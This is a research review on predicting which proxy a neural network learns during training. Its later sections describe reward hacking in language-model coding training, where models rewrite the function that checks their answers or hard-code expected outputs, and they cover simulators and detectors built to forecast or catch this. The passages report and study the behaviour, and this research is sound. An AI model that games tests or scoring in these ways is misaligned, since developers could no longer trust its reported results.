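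Ordinary shuffling should have smaller effects than these, because most runs use a new order every epoch. LeDoux found that the influence of order then pointed in a different direction each time and largely cancelled out. With a smaller modulus and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, the network learned the task with or without a fixed order. Repeating one random order reduced the number of epochs needed by 9% to 32%, depending on the weight decay.

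The task also suits the method, because almost any fixed order of the numbers contains frequencies that help to solve it. LeDoux ran the reshuffled and answer-sorted versions with only one seed. Reordering the examples changes which of them share a batch, so the experiment does not separate the effect of sequence from that of grouping. Since the choice of frequency doesn't affect the answers, the experiment shows that order can determine which representation a network learns, but leaves open whether it can determine which proxy the network adopts.

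### Different weights, same proxy

None of the perturbation experiments measured which proxy the network adopted either. Altıntaş and colleagues compared weights, losses and internal activity. Zhou and colleagues compared answers, but on ordinary test images, not in a conflict test.

Two networks can end up in different basins and still follow the same proxy. They might detect colour with different neurons, or make different mistakes on unusual images, while both classify by colour. The ResNet20s that Scimeca and colleagues trained on coloured shapes relied mainly on colour whichever random weights they started from. Altıntaş and colleagues found that changing one initial weight can send a network of this kind into another basin, so the ResNet20s that started from entirely different weights almost certainly ended in different basins. It was easy to predict that they would rely on colour,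 even though their final weights would have been very hard to predict.

Weights may also keep changing after the behaviour that matters has settled. *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* reports that networks separated by a small initial change continue to drift apart slowly after they reach their best performance. A forecaster who waits for the weights to stop diverging might therefore never make a prediction.

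Sometimes, though, networks in the same basin do adopt the same proxy. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports this for McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, where high barriers separated the group that followed word overlap from the group that relied on it less. The researchers calculated these barriers from ordinary examples, without the conflict test, yet a model's group predicted its conflict-test score much better than the sharpness of its basin did.

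The match was imperfect because models in one basin can follow the same proxy to different degrees. When Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two overlap-following models, the mixture had a lower loss on the conflict test than either original. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* found that the two groups differed internally mainly in BERT's later layers. A distance that counts every weight equally may therefore mostly reflect differences unrelated to overlap.

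Juneja and colleagues also followed a set of models during fine-tuning on a different task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Overlap-following models near the border between the groups sometimes drifted towards the other group, while those near the centre of their own group became more firmly part of it. The researchers conclude that it may be possible to detect a model's final strategy early. This is the best evidence that the choice of proxy can be settled before training ends, but they observed each run only once and did not fork it to see what else could have happened.

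No published study appears to have forked runs at several points in training and measured the proxy itself. McCoy and colleagues came closest, because their 100 runs amount to a fork at a single checkpoint, the pretrained BERT. Their scores on swapped sentences varied widely, which shows that the outcome was not yet settled at that point, but the runs also differed in the classifier's initial weights, so data order may not account for the whole spread. The disagreement rate on ordinary questions would have revealed little of this spread, because pairs of these models agreed on 93.1% of labels on average.

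### Forking runs to find the point of commitment

The missing experiment needs only existing methods. Researchers would train one network, save checkpoints, and continue training from each one 20 times, changing only the data order. They would then use conflict tests to identify which proxy each of the 80 or so finished networks adopted. For each checkpoint, they would calculate agreement, the share of continuations that adopted the more common proxy, and plot it against the checkpoint's training step.

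With three checkpoints, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Forked at step | Ended with colour | Ended with shape | Agreement | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The last column is *p*(1 − *p*), with *p* estimated from the counts. It limits how accurate any forecast made from that checkpoint alone can be. The researchers draw the new data orders independently, so the checkpoint contains no information about which order comes next. If 60% of continuations from step 0 end with colour, even a forecaster who understood the initial weights perfectly could give colour only a 60% chance. By step 2,000 they could say 90%, if they had a way to infer it from the checkpoint.

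A run is committed once ordinary further training no longer changes its proxy. In this example, commitment seems to happen between steps 2,000 and 10,000, and more checkpoints in that interval would narrow it down. But with only 20 continuations, even if one in ten would really end with shape, all 20 would still end with colour about 12% of the time. A count of 20 to 0 rules out a rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 continuations without an exception. The early rise is uncertain too, since a gap as large as the one between 12 and 18 would appear about 6% of the time if the true rates were equal.

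All the continuations can also agree because each makes the same change later in training. Language models tend to adopt the overlap proxy early and abandon it afterwards, according to *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022), so 20 continuations might agree on a proxy that the checkpoint does not yet follow, which would make the outcome predictable before the network had adopted it. Running the conflict test on the checkpoint itself would show whether it already follows the proxy. Some late forks should also get a full-length continuation, as in Frankle and colleagues' check, because copies of any network will agree if no training remains.

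Forking a single run can't show how much the initial weights matter. A base rate of 60% could mean that every set of initial weights leads to colour 60% of the time, or that 60% of them always lead to colour and the rest always lead to shape. To find out, researchers would fork many runs and estimate *q*, the chance of colour, for each one. The base-rate score then splits into two parts,

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *q*(1 − *q*) + variance of *q*,

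where *p* is the average of *q* over the runs. The variance is the most that a forecaster could gain by reading checkpoints from that step. Suppose that at step 2,000 six runs in ten have a 90% chance of colour and the other four have a 15% chance. The base rate is 60% and its score is 0.24. The best possible forecast from the checkpoints scores 0.105, so there is 0.135 to gain. If *q* were 60% for every run, there would be nothing to gain, however carefully anyone examined the weights.

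To test whether knowing the data order would help, researchers could run another set of continuations that keep the original order but change the weights by one part in ten million, as Zhou and colleagues did. If these also split 12 to 8, the choice of proxy is chaotic at that checkpoint, and even a forecaster who knew every future batch could do little better than 60% without an almost exact replay. If all 20 agree, the earlier split came from the order of the batches, and a forecaster who knows that order might be able to predict the result.

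In the simplified maze, where a full run takes about 40 minutes, 20 continuations from each of four checkpoints would take at most 53 GPU hours. Each continuation would get a new seed for its levels and actions, because a reinforcement-learning agent has no fixed data order to change.

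## Reading the proxy from checkpoints, and when early readings mislead

Forking a run shows whether its outcome is settled, but every fork requires more training. Following a run by giving each saved checkpoint a conflict test takes less compute. The tester gives every checkpoint the same questions, using a frozen copy of the network so that the test doesn't train it. The questions have to stay out of the training data, because even a small share of them could change the outcome, as levels with a moved coin did in CoinRun.

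Each conflict question also needs a control question on which the candidates agree. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) tests whether a small language model uses a name to choose a pronoun. After "Sue cried because", the correct pronoun is "she", but "he" is more common in the training text. After "Tom cried because", "he" is both correct and more common. A model that gets only the Tom sentence right is probably following overall frequency, while one that gets both wrong may not be able to handle such sentences at all.

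Training loss and ordinary test accuracy can't replace the conflict test if they are measured on examples where the candidates agree, for the same reason that training reward can't.

### Two rules for forming a question

The clearest evidence on how far to trust checkpoint readings comes from a grammar task. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right with either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

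The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The first word is enough to tell them apart. On a test of such sentences, a network scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear rule. Guessing gives about 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that the network has learned the linear rule rather than nothing.

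The researchers trained each version of the task with the same 50 seeds for 300,000 steps. Every run reached 100% on ordinary questions, and training loss was similar across seeds. On the conflict test, final scores for runs of the same recipe ranged from 0% to 100%.

The odds depended on a second task mixed into the training data, in which the network only had to copy a statement. Copying doesn't involve moving a verb, so the statements could include ones like the sentence about the unicorn that doesn't sing, where a clause interrupts the main sentence. Linguists call this centre embedding, and Qin and colleagues use its frequency as their measure of data complexity. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when no copied statement contained centre embedding, but the runs strongly favoured the rule when every one did. Replacing as little as 1% of those centre-embedded statements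 with simpler ones made the hierarchical rule noticeably less likely.

So for some recipes, a forecaster can predict the rule from the data and has little need to read checkpoints. The readings are most useful, but also least steady, for mixed data, where runs with different seeds end with different rules.

### Measuring how much a run oscillates

Qin and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and measured instability by total variation, the mean absolute change in conflict-test accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

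TV = average of |Acc*ₜ* − Acc*ₜ*₋₁|.

Here are two invented runs with six readings each, which means five changes to average:

| Run | Conflict-test accuracy at successive checkpoints | Sum of changes | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 96%, 98%, 97%, 99%, 100%, 100% | 6 points | 1.2 points |
| Oscillating | 10%, 70%, 30%, 90%, 40%, 100% | 270 points | 54 points |

Both runs finish at 100%. Any of the six readings from the steady run would have given the right forecast, but the forecast for the oscillating run depends on which reading is used, and even the last one is weak evidence about what would happen over another 2,000 steps.

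In the experiments, stable runs (those with low total variation) ended near 0% or near 100%, whatever the mix of data. With a mix containing 10% simpler statements, some stable runs ended near 0% and others near 100%. Less stable runs tended to finish further from either extreme and were more common with mixed data. Some were still fluctuating at the end of training, although the learning rate had been falling throughout.

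Training can be stable even when a network hasn't adopted a general rule. Qin and colleagues also varied the diversity of the data, measured by the number of different sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks memorised. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and did no better than guessing on very different ones. With 5 to 20 structures, accuracy oscillated, and with 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on a rule. A tester who sees a steady score in the middle of the range should therefore split the questions by type before labelling the network.

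A run can also reverse completely and still have low total variation. Over 150 checkpoints, a single switch from 0% to 100% adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the average. Qin and colleagues calculated total variation for whole runs, which is fine for describing them afterwards, but a forecaster has only the checkpoints so far and should look at the recent ones separately.

Small tests add some variation. If a network's true accuracy stays at 50% and the tester draws 100 new questions at each checkpoint, chance alone produces a total variation of about 5.6 points. Reusing the same questions avoids most of this variation.

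A single early reading would have been misleading on the original version of the dataset. Shortly after the training loss levelled off, every run scored 0% on the conflict test, so someone who tested the checkpoints at that point would have predicted the linear rule for all of them. Accuracy then began to rise, with large swings in many runs and large differences between seeds. The early scores accurately described each network at the time, but because they were identical, they could not be used to predict which runs would leave the linear rule.

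### Why a network can switch

One reason a reading can change quickly is that a network may contain both rules at once. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) looked for both rules by pruning, or removing some attention heads (the parts that move information between words) and testing what is left. They found one subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule. The two continued to coexist during training, even when the whole network behaved much more like one of them.

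When the researchers added training examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, subnetworks for the other rule disappeared. This suggests that the search was finding something training had put there, although a flexible enough search over subnetworks might find almost any behaviour. If so, the network can switch rules with only a change in the balance between two existing mechanisms. The conflict test measures which mechanism currently prevails, so a score of 0% doesn't show that the other is absent.

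Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference for the hierarchical rule by simplicity. They wrote grammars that follow each rule and compared their fit to the data and their simplicity. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar had the better combination of fit and simplicity, and failed to learn it in a case where the linear grammar did. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule after the linear one, or why seeds differ. They attribute both to competition between parts of the training data. The two accounts are compatible if simplicity helps determine which rule a network ends up using, but only the competition account gives a forecaster a reason to distrust early readings.

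### Late switches to the intended rule

Researchers had missed the switch for some time because they stopped training too early, commonly when accuracy on ordinary held-out examples stopped improving. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained well past that point. On question formation, average accuracy on the conflict test was below 40% where early stopping would have ended training. It reached 80% with longer training, and several seeds came close to 100%. The researchers call this structural grokking. Unlike in the arithmetic grokking that Hubinger cited, the network already answers ordinary new examples correctly before it changes the rule it uses.

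The published curves in Qin and colleagues' study average ten seeds and rise gradually, but many individual runs swung widely, so the average curve is not a reliable guide to what a single run will do next.

Whether a run switched at all depended on both its setup and its seed. Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and counted the seeds that eventually passed 80%. Most seeds did at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks.

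They also looked for an internal measurement that would predict the switch. Weight size and attention sparsity (how narrowly each word attends to others) grew during training at every depth, and neither identified the depths that succeeded. They had more success measuring how closely a network's internal computation resembled a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. This measure was highest at the best depth. That makes it useful for comparing depths, but doesn't establish that it can pick out the successful seeds at a given depth. Networks that never switched also built trees close to the correct grammar, so grammatical structure inside a checkpoint is not enough to predict that the network's behaviour will follow the grammar.

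### Rules that a network learns and then loses

Switches can also go the other way. Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text for 4,400 steps. In one run, it chose "she" after a girl's name in 94% of new test items by step 925, but by step 3,500 its score was close to zero. The model could still complete such sentences, but it had gone back to the more common pronoun. It still got the control items right, the training data had not changed, and the switch was not visible in the loss curve.

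Li and Sreedhar also tracked a contrast margin, which is the average of

log *p*(she) − log *p*(he)

over a set of prompts with girls' names. The margin is positive when the model favours the rule. In the two runs where this measure met their quality check, it crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000. This is good evidence that the common pronoun displaced the rule. As an early warning, the crossing is of little use, because it came at most 100 steps ahead.

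The training data gave much earlier warning. In a collection of simple children's stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name, the rule survived in all nine runs. It survived in none of the runs on web text, where such examples are much rarer. The two collections differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited the stories directly. For a second rule, the choice of "an" before a vowel, they changed a growing share of the correct examples into incorrect ones:

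| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Mean final accuracy | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 95–98% |
| 50% | 67% | 55–76% |
| 75% | 29% | 13–47% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The seeds barely differ at the two extremes but vary widely in between, as in the grammar task, where mixed data made individual runs hard to forecast.

The researchers tried to reverse the loss by adding sentences with girls' names and "she" to the web text, at up to three times the density that had maintained the rule in the stories, but no run recovered in a way that passed the controls. Concentrating the extra sentences before the rule usually collapsed didn't work either. One seed kept the rule only until the extra sentences stopped.

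Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions before seeing the relevant data, of which 22 succeeded, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. In the main experiments, the frequency of supporting examples separated the rules that survived from those that were lost, but their formula for locating that boundary failed. The models were also small. In the public Pythia language models, the same pronoun rule appeared early at every size from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it later collapsed only in models smaller than 410 million. Even so, a designer who saw the intended rule at step 925 and stopped testing would have been wrong about the finished model.

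### When the data change

A planned change in the training data can overturn an early reading even faster. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added a texture to each photograph in CIFAR-10. They defined early cue precision as the probability that the texture matches the object's class in the first stage of training. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at 10% precision the texture carries no information about the object. In the second stage, the texture was a highly reliable shortcut for every network.

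The conflict test used pictures in which the object and the texture belonged to different classes. The results are averages over two architectures and three seeds:

| Early cue precision | Epochs of second stage | Answered with the object | Answered with the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 75% | 0 | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 10% | 1 | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 10% | 48 | 0% | 100% |

Before the second stage, the networks with low cue precision were weak classifiers, but they weren't following the texture. They answered wrongly 69.5% of the time. If those errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the texture's class would have received about 7.7% of all answers, and it received slightly less than that. One epoch of shortcut-rich training reversed this, and after 48 epochs every network followed the texture, regardless of its early training.

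The benefit of early training lasted longer in some other networks. On handwritten digits with textures, a small convolutional network still correctly classified 63.3% of conflict images after one epoch of the second stage if the cue's precision had been 25% in early training, compared with 12.5% of images if the precision had been 75%. Park and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep the cue unreliable throughout later training. For a forecaster, this means that a conflict test before fine-tuning measures the proxy that the first dataset produced and can't replace a test under the data that come next.

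### The timing depends on the seed

The timing of a switch can vary between seeds, which makes knowing that one is coming less useful to a forecaster. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained models to generate black-and-white images of 36 squares, divided into groups of six. Each group had to contain an even number of black squares. A model could follow this rule or reproduce images from its training set.

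With 4,096 training images, the GPT-style models, which generate one square at a time, learned the rule anywhere from about step 2,000 to about step 20,000. One stayed near 50% accuracy for a while before completing the switch. A forecaster who looked at step 5,000 would have divided these runs into two groups, even though the groups later behaved alike. If training had stopped at that step, the finished models would have differed because some learned the rule later than others.

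The diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, sometimes ended differently as well. Two of three learned the rule at around step 100,000. The third never reached 90% accuracy and began to reproduce its training images. In these models, Wang and colleagues found that the time at which memorisation starts depends mainly on the number of training images *N* and is roughly

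35 × *N*^1.14 steps,

or about 460,000 steps for 4,096 images. The recipe therefore sets a rough deadline for learning the rule, while the seed affects whether a run meets it. With groups of four and at least 32,768 images, the task was easier and all the seeds switched at nearly the same time. The timing varied most when the rule was close to the limit of what the networks could learn.

There were only a few runs of each kind, and memorisation is not a spurious proxy in the usual sense. Still, the tenfold range makes it risky to use the timing of one run's switch to predict another's.

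### When a checkpoint deserves trust

The first thing to look for is the same reading at several checkpoints. In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues counted a rule as learned only when accuracy stayed above the threshold for five consecutive evaluations, so that a brief spike wouldn't count. The same criterion works for proxies if the network also keeps solving the control questions. The oscillating run in the table above would never meet it. The five readings should cover a substantial stretch of training, because checkpoints a few steps apart are almost the same network and will give the same reading even if the network is about to switch proxies.

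The label should also stay the same after further training, which can be tested directly by forking the checkpoint and continuing to train the copies. The copies have to train past the point where a switch usually happens, which can be estimated from finished runs of the same recipe, with extra time for the slowest seeds.

Finally, the forecaster needs to know whether the developer plans to change the data. If the developer will fine-tune the model or alter the data mixture, the continued copies have to go through that stage too.

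Finished runs can show how well these signs predict the final rule. Suppose five consecutive readings by step 50,000 indicated the linear rule in 40 of 100 earlier runs, and 38 of those 40 ended with it. A new run with the same readings then has roughly a 95% chance of ending with the linear rule. If 60 of the 100 runs ended with that rule, the readings raise the forecast from 60% to 95%. The runs that Qin and colleagues trained, with about 150 readings each, would be enough to estimate this probability for question formation. The estimate would apply only to new runs with the same recipe and number of training steps.

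## Forecasting reward hacking in language-model training

A forecast that holds for only one training recipe is of limited use to a developer who hasn't chosen one. Research on reward hacking has made more progress towards forecasts that apply across recipes. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In coding tasks, the score usually comes from running the model's program against tests. The model might alter the tests, or write a program that returns the expected answers without computing them.

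A coding hack earns reward directly, unlike running right in CoinRun, which earned nothing on its own. Training therefore makes the hack more likely each time it works. Its advantage is largest on problems the model can't solve, where an honest attempt would fail. These problems act as conflict tests within the training data, and researchers who keep a second, hidden set of tests can count hacks during training.

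Reward hacks don't have to involve tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what they exploit. A model can exaggerate surface features that raise its score, such as length or flattery, or produce reasoning that looks sound but isn't. It can also exploit the biases of whatever judges its answers, or tamper with the tests and logs that the judge relies on.

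### A record of 325 runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run starts, when reward hacking will take over. They recorded 325 runs of Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters training on programming problems. The runs cover 33 recipes, which differ in model size, problem order, number of outputs per problem and settings such as the learning rate. The runs took about 9,000 GPU hours in total.

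Each run had one of two loopholes. In the first, found in 305 of the runs, the model could write its own version of the function that checks its answer. In the second, code passed if it worked on the few examples printed in the problem. A successful hack through either loophole earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution. Code that compiled but failed earned 0.5 points.

Deng and colleagues label every output "correct", "hack" or "other". For the first loophole, they count a harmful checking function as a hack even when the code itself fails or happens to be correct. For the second, they count code as a hack only if it passes all the printed examples and none of the other tests.

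Failed attempts at hacking are worth counting because they help detectors recognise hacks. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognise hacks by a coding model that could edit its own tests. They measured how often a detector scored an attempted hack higher than an honest answer to the same problem, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained only on successful hacks did this between 13% and 65% of the time, while those trained on all attempts did it at least 96% of the time.

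Deng and colleagues forecast the onset of hacking, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. If a run never reaches that point, they use its last step.

### Simulating a run

SimHack is a simulator that leaves out the network's weights. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model's next output will be correct, a hack or something else. To estimate the starting values for the first loophole, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each problem before reinforcement learning began.

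At each simulated step, the recipe determines which problems come up (usually 16) and how many outputs each one gets (also usually 16). The simulator draws that many outcomes at random from the problem's three probabilities. It then compares each outcome with the others for the same problem, as the real training algorithm does:

*a* = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose one of 16 outputs is a hack and the other 15 compile but fail. The hack gets *a* = 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight of those failures had been correct solutions, the hack would get only 0.88. Training therefore reinforces a rare hack most strongly on problems where none of the model's outputs are correct solutions.

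The simulator then updates the probabilities for all the problems, including those that did not come up. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of how common a behaviour is relative to "other". Let Δ be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of hacking on one problem. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the rule is

Δ(next step) = (1 + η*A*)Δ + η*b*,

where η follows the learning rate, and *A* and *b* depend on the outcomes just drawn. The term *b* raises or lowers the tendency directly, and *A* strengthens or weakens the change so far. If the model starts with one hack for every 999 failures on a problem, the two become equally common when Δ reaches ln 999, or about 6.9.

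*A* and *b* allow a hack on one problem to make hacks on other problems more likely. With 992 problems and two behaviours to track, a full table of these effects would have almost 4 million entries. To avoid estimating them all, Deng and colleagues give each combination of problem and behaviour two short lists of numbers, one for the influence it sends and one for the influence it receives. Multiplying one combination's sending list by another's receiving list gives the effect of the first on the second. They fit these numbers to a few completed runs, called reference runs, by choosing the values that make the recorded outputs most likely. They then hold the numbers fixed, simulate a new recipe 100 times, and use the spread of simulated onsets as the forecast.

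### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of the smaller model under one recipe. They used it to forecast the median onset under eight recipes for the larger model, and trained that model 10 times under each. For comparison, they repeatedly split each set of 10 real runs in half and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The table shows the average error in the predicted median.

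| Target recipe | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 outputs per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 outputs per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

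The zeros in the first row almost certainly mean that hacking never reached 50% at the lower learning rate, so every run, real or simulated, was assigned the last step as its onset. Predicting this correctly is useful, but it lowers the average errors. Over the other seven recipes, the errors average 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs.

Simulations based on a smaller model can beat real runs of the recipe in question partly because the median of five runs is noisy, and here it is being used to predict another noisy median. Someone who knew each recipe's true median would still have an error roughly 71% as large as that of the five runs, or about 19% over these seven recipes. The simulator's error was even lower, so some of its accuracy was probably luck.

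The simulator has much less of an advantage over five real runs in predicting early onsets. A developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over needs to know about the runs in which it starts early, so Deng and colleagues also scored forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs reach onset. Their score penalises forecasts that are too late more than those that are too early. The average loss was 7.9% for the simulator and 8.3% for five real runs, and the simulator did better on only four of the seven informative recipes.

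The simulator ranked the recipes more accurately than the five runs did, with a rank correlation between predicted and real onsets of 0.85, compared with 0.67. It also used less compute, since the 10 reference runs took about 133 GPU hours in total and a single run of the larger model took about 49. Estimating the starting probabilities requires additional compute. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems produces about a million outputs, roughly as many as 17 of the recorded training runs, but researchers need to do this only once for each starting model.

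Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose an order for the problems. They designed several orders by hand, selected four that looked promising in simulation, and trained real models on these and on four standard orders. Onset took 96.6% more steps on average with the selected orders than with the standard ones. Models trained on the selected orders also produced 4.7% more honest correct solutions before onset. The researchers report no real runs for the orders they discarded, so the delay may owe as much to how they designed the orders as to the simulator.

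### How much the starting rate reveals

Deng and colleagues found that a simpler method, predicting earlier onset for models that hack more often before training, can fail. One starting model hacked more often than another but took substantially longer to reach onset. Even with the same starting model, and so the same starting rate, the time of onset varied a great deal with the problem order, the learning rate and the number of outputs.

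Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives more support to the starting rate. Researchers at the company asked a language model with a billion parameters for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They repeated this with six words:

| Rewarded word | Share of outputs before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
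| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

More common words took over sooner, and even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that a rare hack isn't safe, because it only takes longer to spread. The measurements for the rarest words are weak, though. All six percentages match whole numbers out of 640 outputs, which would mean the three rarest words had appeared once, twice and three times.

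In another experiment, the rewarded word was always "silver", but the researchers varied how they scored the visible task, which was to write a short text that met a list of conditions. When the model had to meet every condition to earn anything, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" reached 50% after 38 steps. "Silver" took 47 or 51 steps to reach 50% when the visible task was so easy that the model had a perfect score from the start, and 58 or 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at the task. The prompts were the same, so the starting rate can't explain why one onset came twice as late as another.

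The starting rate is informative when everything else stays the same, as it did in the experiment with six words, but it is a poor way to compare training recipes that also differ in how much reward the model can get without cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two of the models began cheating when the true reward levelled off, and two others began when it fell. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when there are few correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

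### A rare hack that took over

Starting rates can also mislead forecasters about which behaviour will spread. With the second loophole, most early outputs that passed only the printed examples were faulty attempts at a real solution. Code that simply returned the expected answers was much rarer at first, but it came to dominate during training.

An experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggests why. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that accepted one wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one. The checker made equally many mistakes whether the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem or the same for all 64. Training cut the share of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5% when the wrong answers differed, but the share ended at 16% on average when they were the same.

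This happens because the problems share one set of weights. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on the others too, and a rejection makes it less likely. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered. The learning rate also had a large influence. At a higher rate, training amplified even wrong answers that were accepted on only one problem.

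Returning memorised answers works on almost any problem with printed examples, whereas a faulty algorithm usually works on only one. That could be why memorisation won in the coding runs despite being the rarer hack, although nobody has tested this explanation there. It would also explain why SimHack needs to model effects between problems. When Deng and colleagues ranked problems by how strongly a hack on one encouraged hacks on the others, the top three all produced hard-coded answers or similar shortcuts.

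### When the hack turns up by chance

Runs of the same recipe can also reach onset at very different times. Under the recipe that put hack-prone problems last, the median onset of five runs differed from that of the other five by 44.5% on average. Runs of the same recipe share a problem order in this study, so order can't explain the difference. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the random sampling of outputs and the updates that follow from it.

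Chance matters most when a hack is rare, because training can't reinforce a behaviour until the model has produced it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes simple learning algorithms as finding high-scoring behaviours "more or less by accident". Suppose a hack appears once in 10,000 outputs. With 1,024 outputs per step, it first appears after about 10 steps on average, and with 256 it first appears after about 39. The wait varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. With 256 outputs per step, one run in ten will find the hack within about 4 steps, and another one in ten won't have found it after 90.

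Even if these runs started from identical models and used the same problems in the same order, a forecaster could not tell from the starting weights which ones would produce the hack early without also knowing the random numbers that select each output. With more outputs per step, the hack first appears after fewer steps, and the number of steps varies less, but it still takes 10,000 outputs on average. Deng and colleagues also found that more outputs per problem could make hacking start earlier.

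Rare hacks are also hard to measure in advance. If the model hacks a given problem once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,024 answers will contain no hack about 90% of the time. The simulator can't start from a probability of zero, so Deng and colleagues replace zeros with a small positive number. When a hack is this rare, the predicted onset may depend partly on the number they choose.

Runs can differ even without random sampling during training. Li and colleagues calculated each update in their multiplication experiments from the probabilities of all 100 possible answers, so the network never had to find the wrong answer by chance. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, that answer's final share ranged from 2% to 56% over ten seeds. The average share rose from about 13% to 16%, but five of the ten seeds ended below the starting average, so hacking became rarer in about half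 the runs. Because training involved no sampling, these differences must come from the starting networks, so in principle they are predictable before reinforcement learning starts.

### Warnings from inside the model

A training run's checkpoints may show signs of reward hacking before the hacks become common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such signs in language models trained to code with incomplete tests. They showed each checkpoint the same programming solutions and asked whether each solution solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw might let it pass. Their warning score is the share of known hacks for which the model answered all three questions well.

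For a model with 14 billion parameters, this score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before hacks made up a quarter of the outputs at about step 164. The score also gave information that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were hacks, those with high scores averaged 37% hacks 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

The 40-step lead comes from curves averaged over runs, and Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. These results therefore don't show how reliably the score would warn of hacking in a single new run. If every run eventually hacks, the score can predict when hacking will happen, but there is no difference in final outcome for it to predict.

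They also searched the model's activations, the internal activity that produces its answers, for patterns associated with each of the three abilities. The pattern for recognising an exploitable flaw appeared at about step 96, slightly before the ability showed up in the model's answers at step 103. But the researchers extracted these patterns from a checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common. A forecaster at step 96 of a new run would have to use patterns from an earlier run, which might not apply. Suppressing the patterns reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, which is good evidence that they contribute to it.

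The warning score was most useful when the reward changed. At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training with the complete tests, which lowered hacking from 40% of outputs to 3% but hardly changed the score. When they brought back the incomplete tests, hacking returned much faster than anyone would have expected from the 3% rate alone. It reached a quarter of outputs after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

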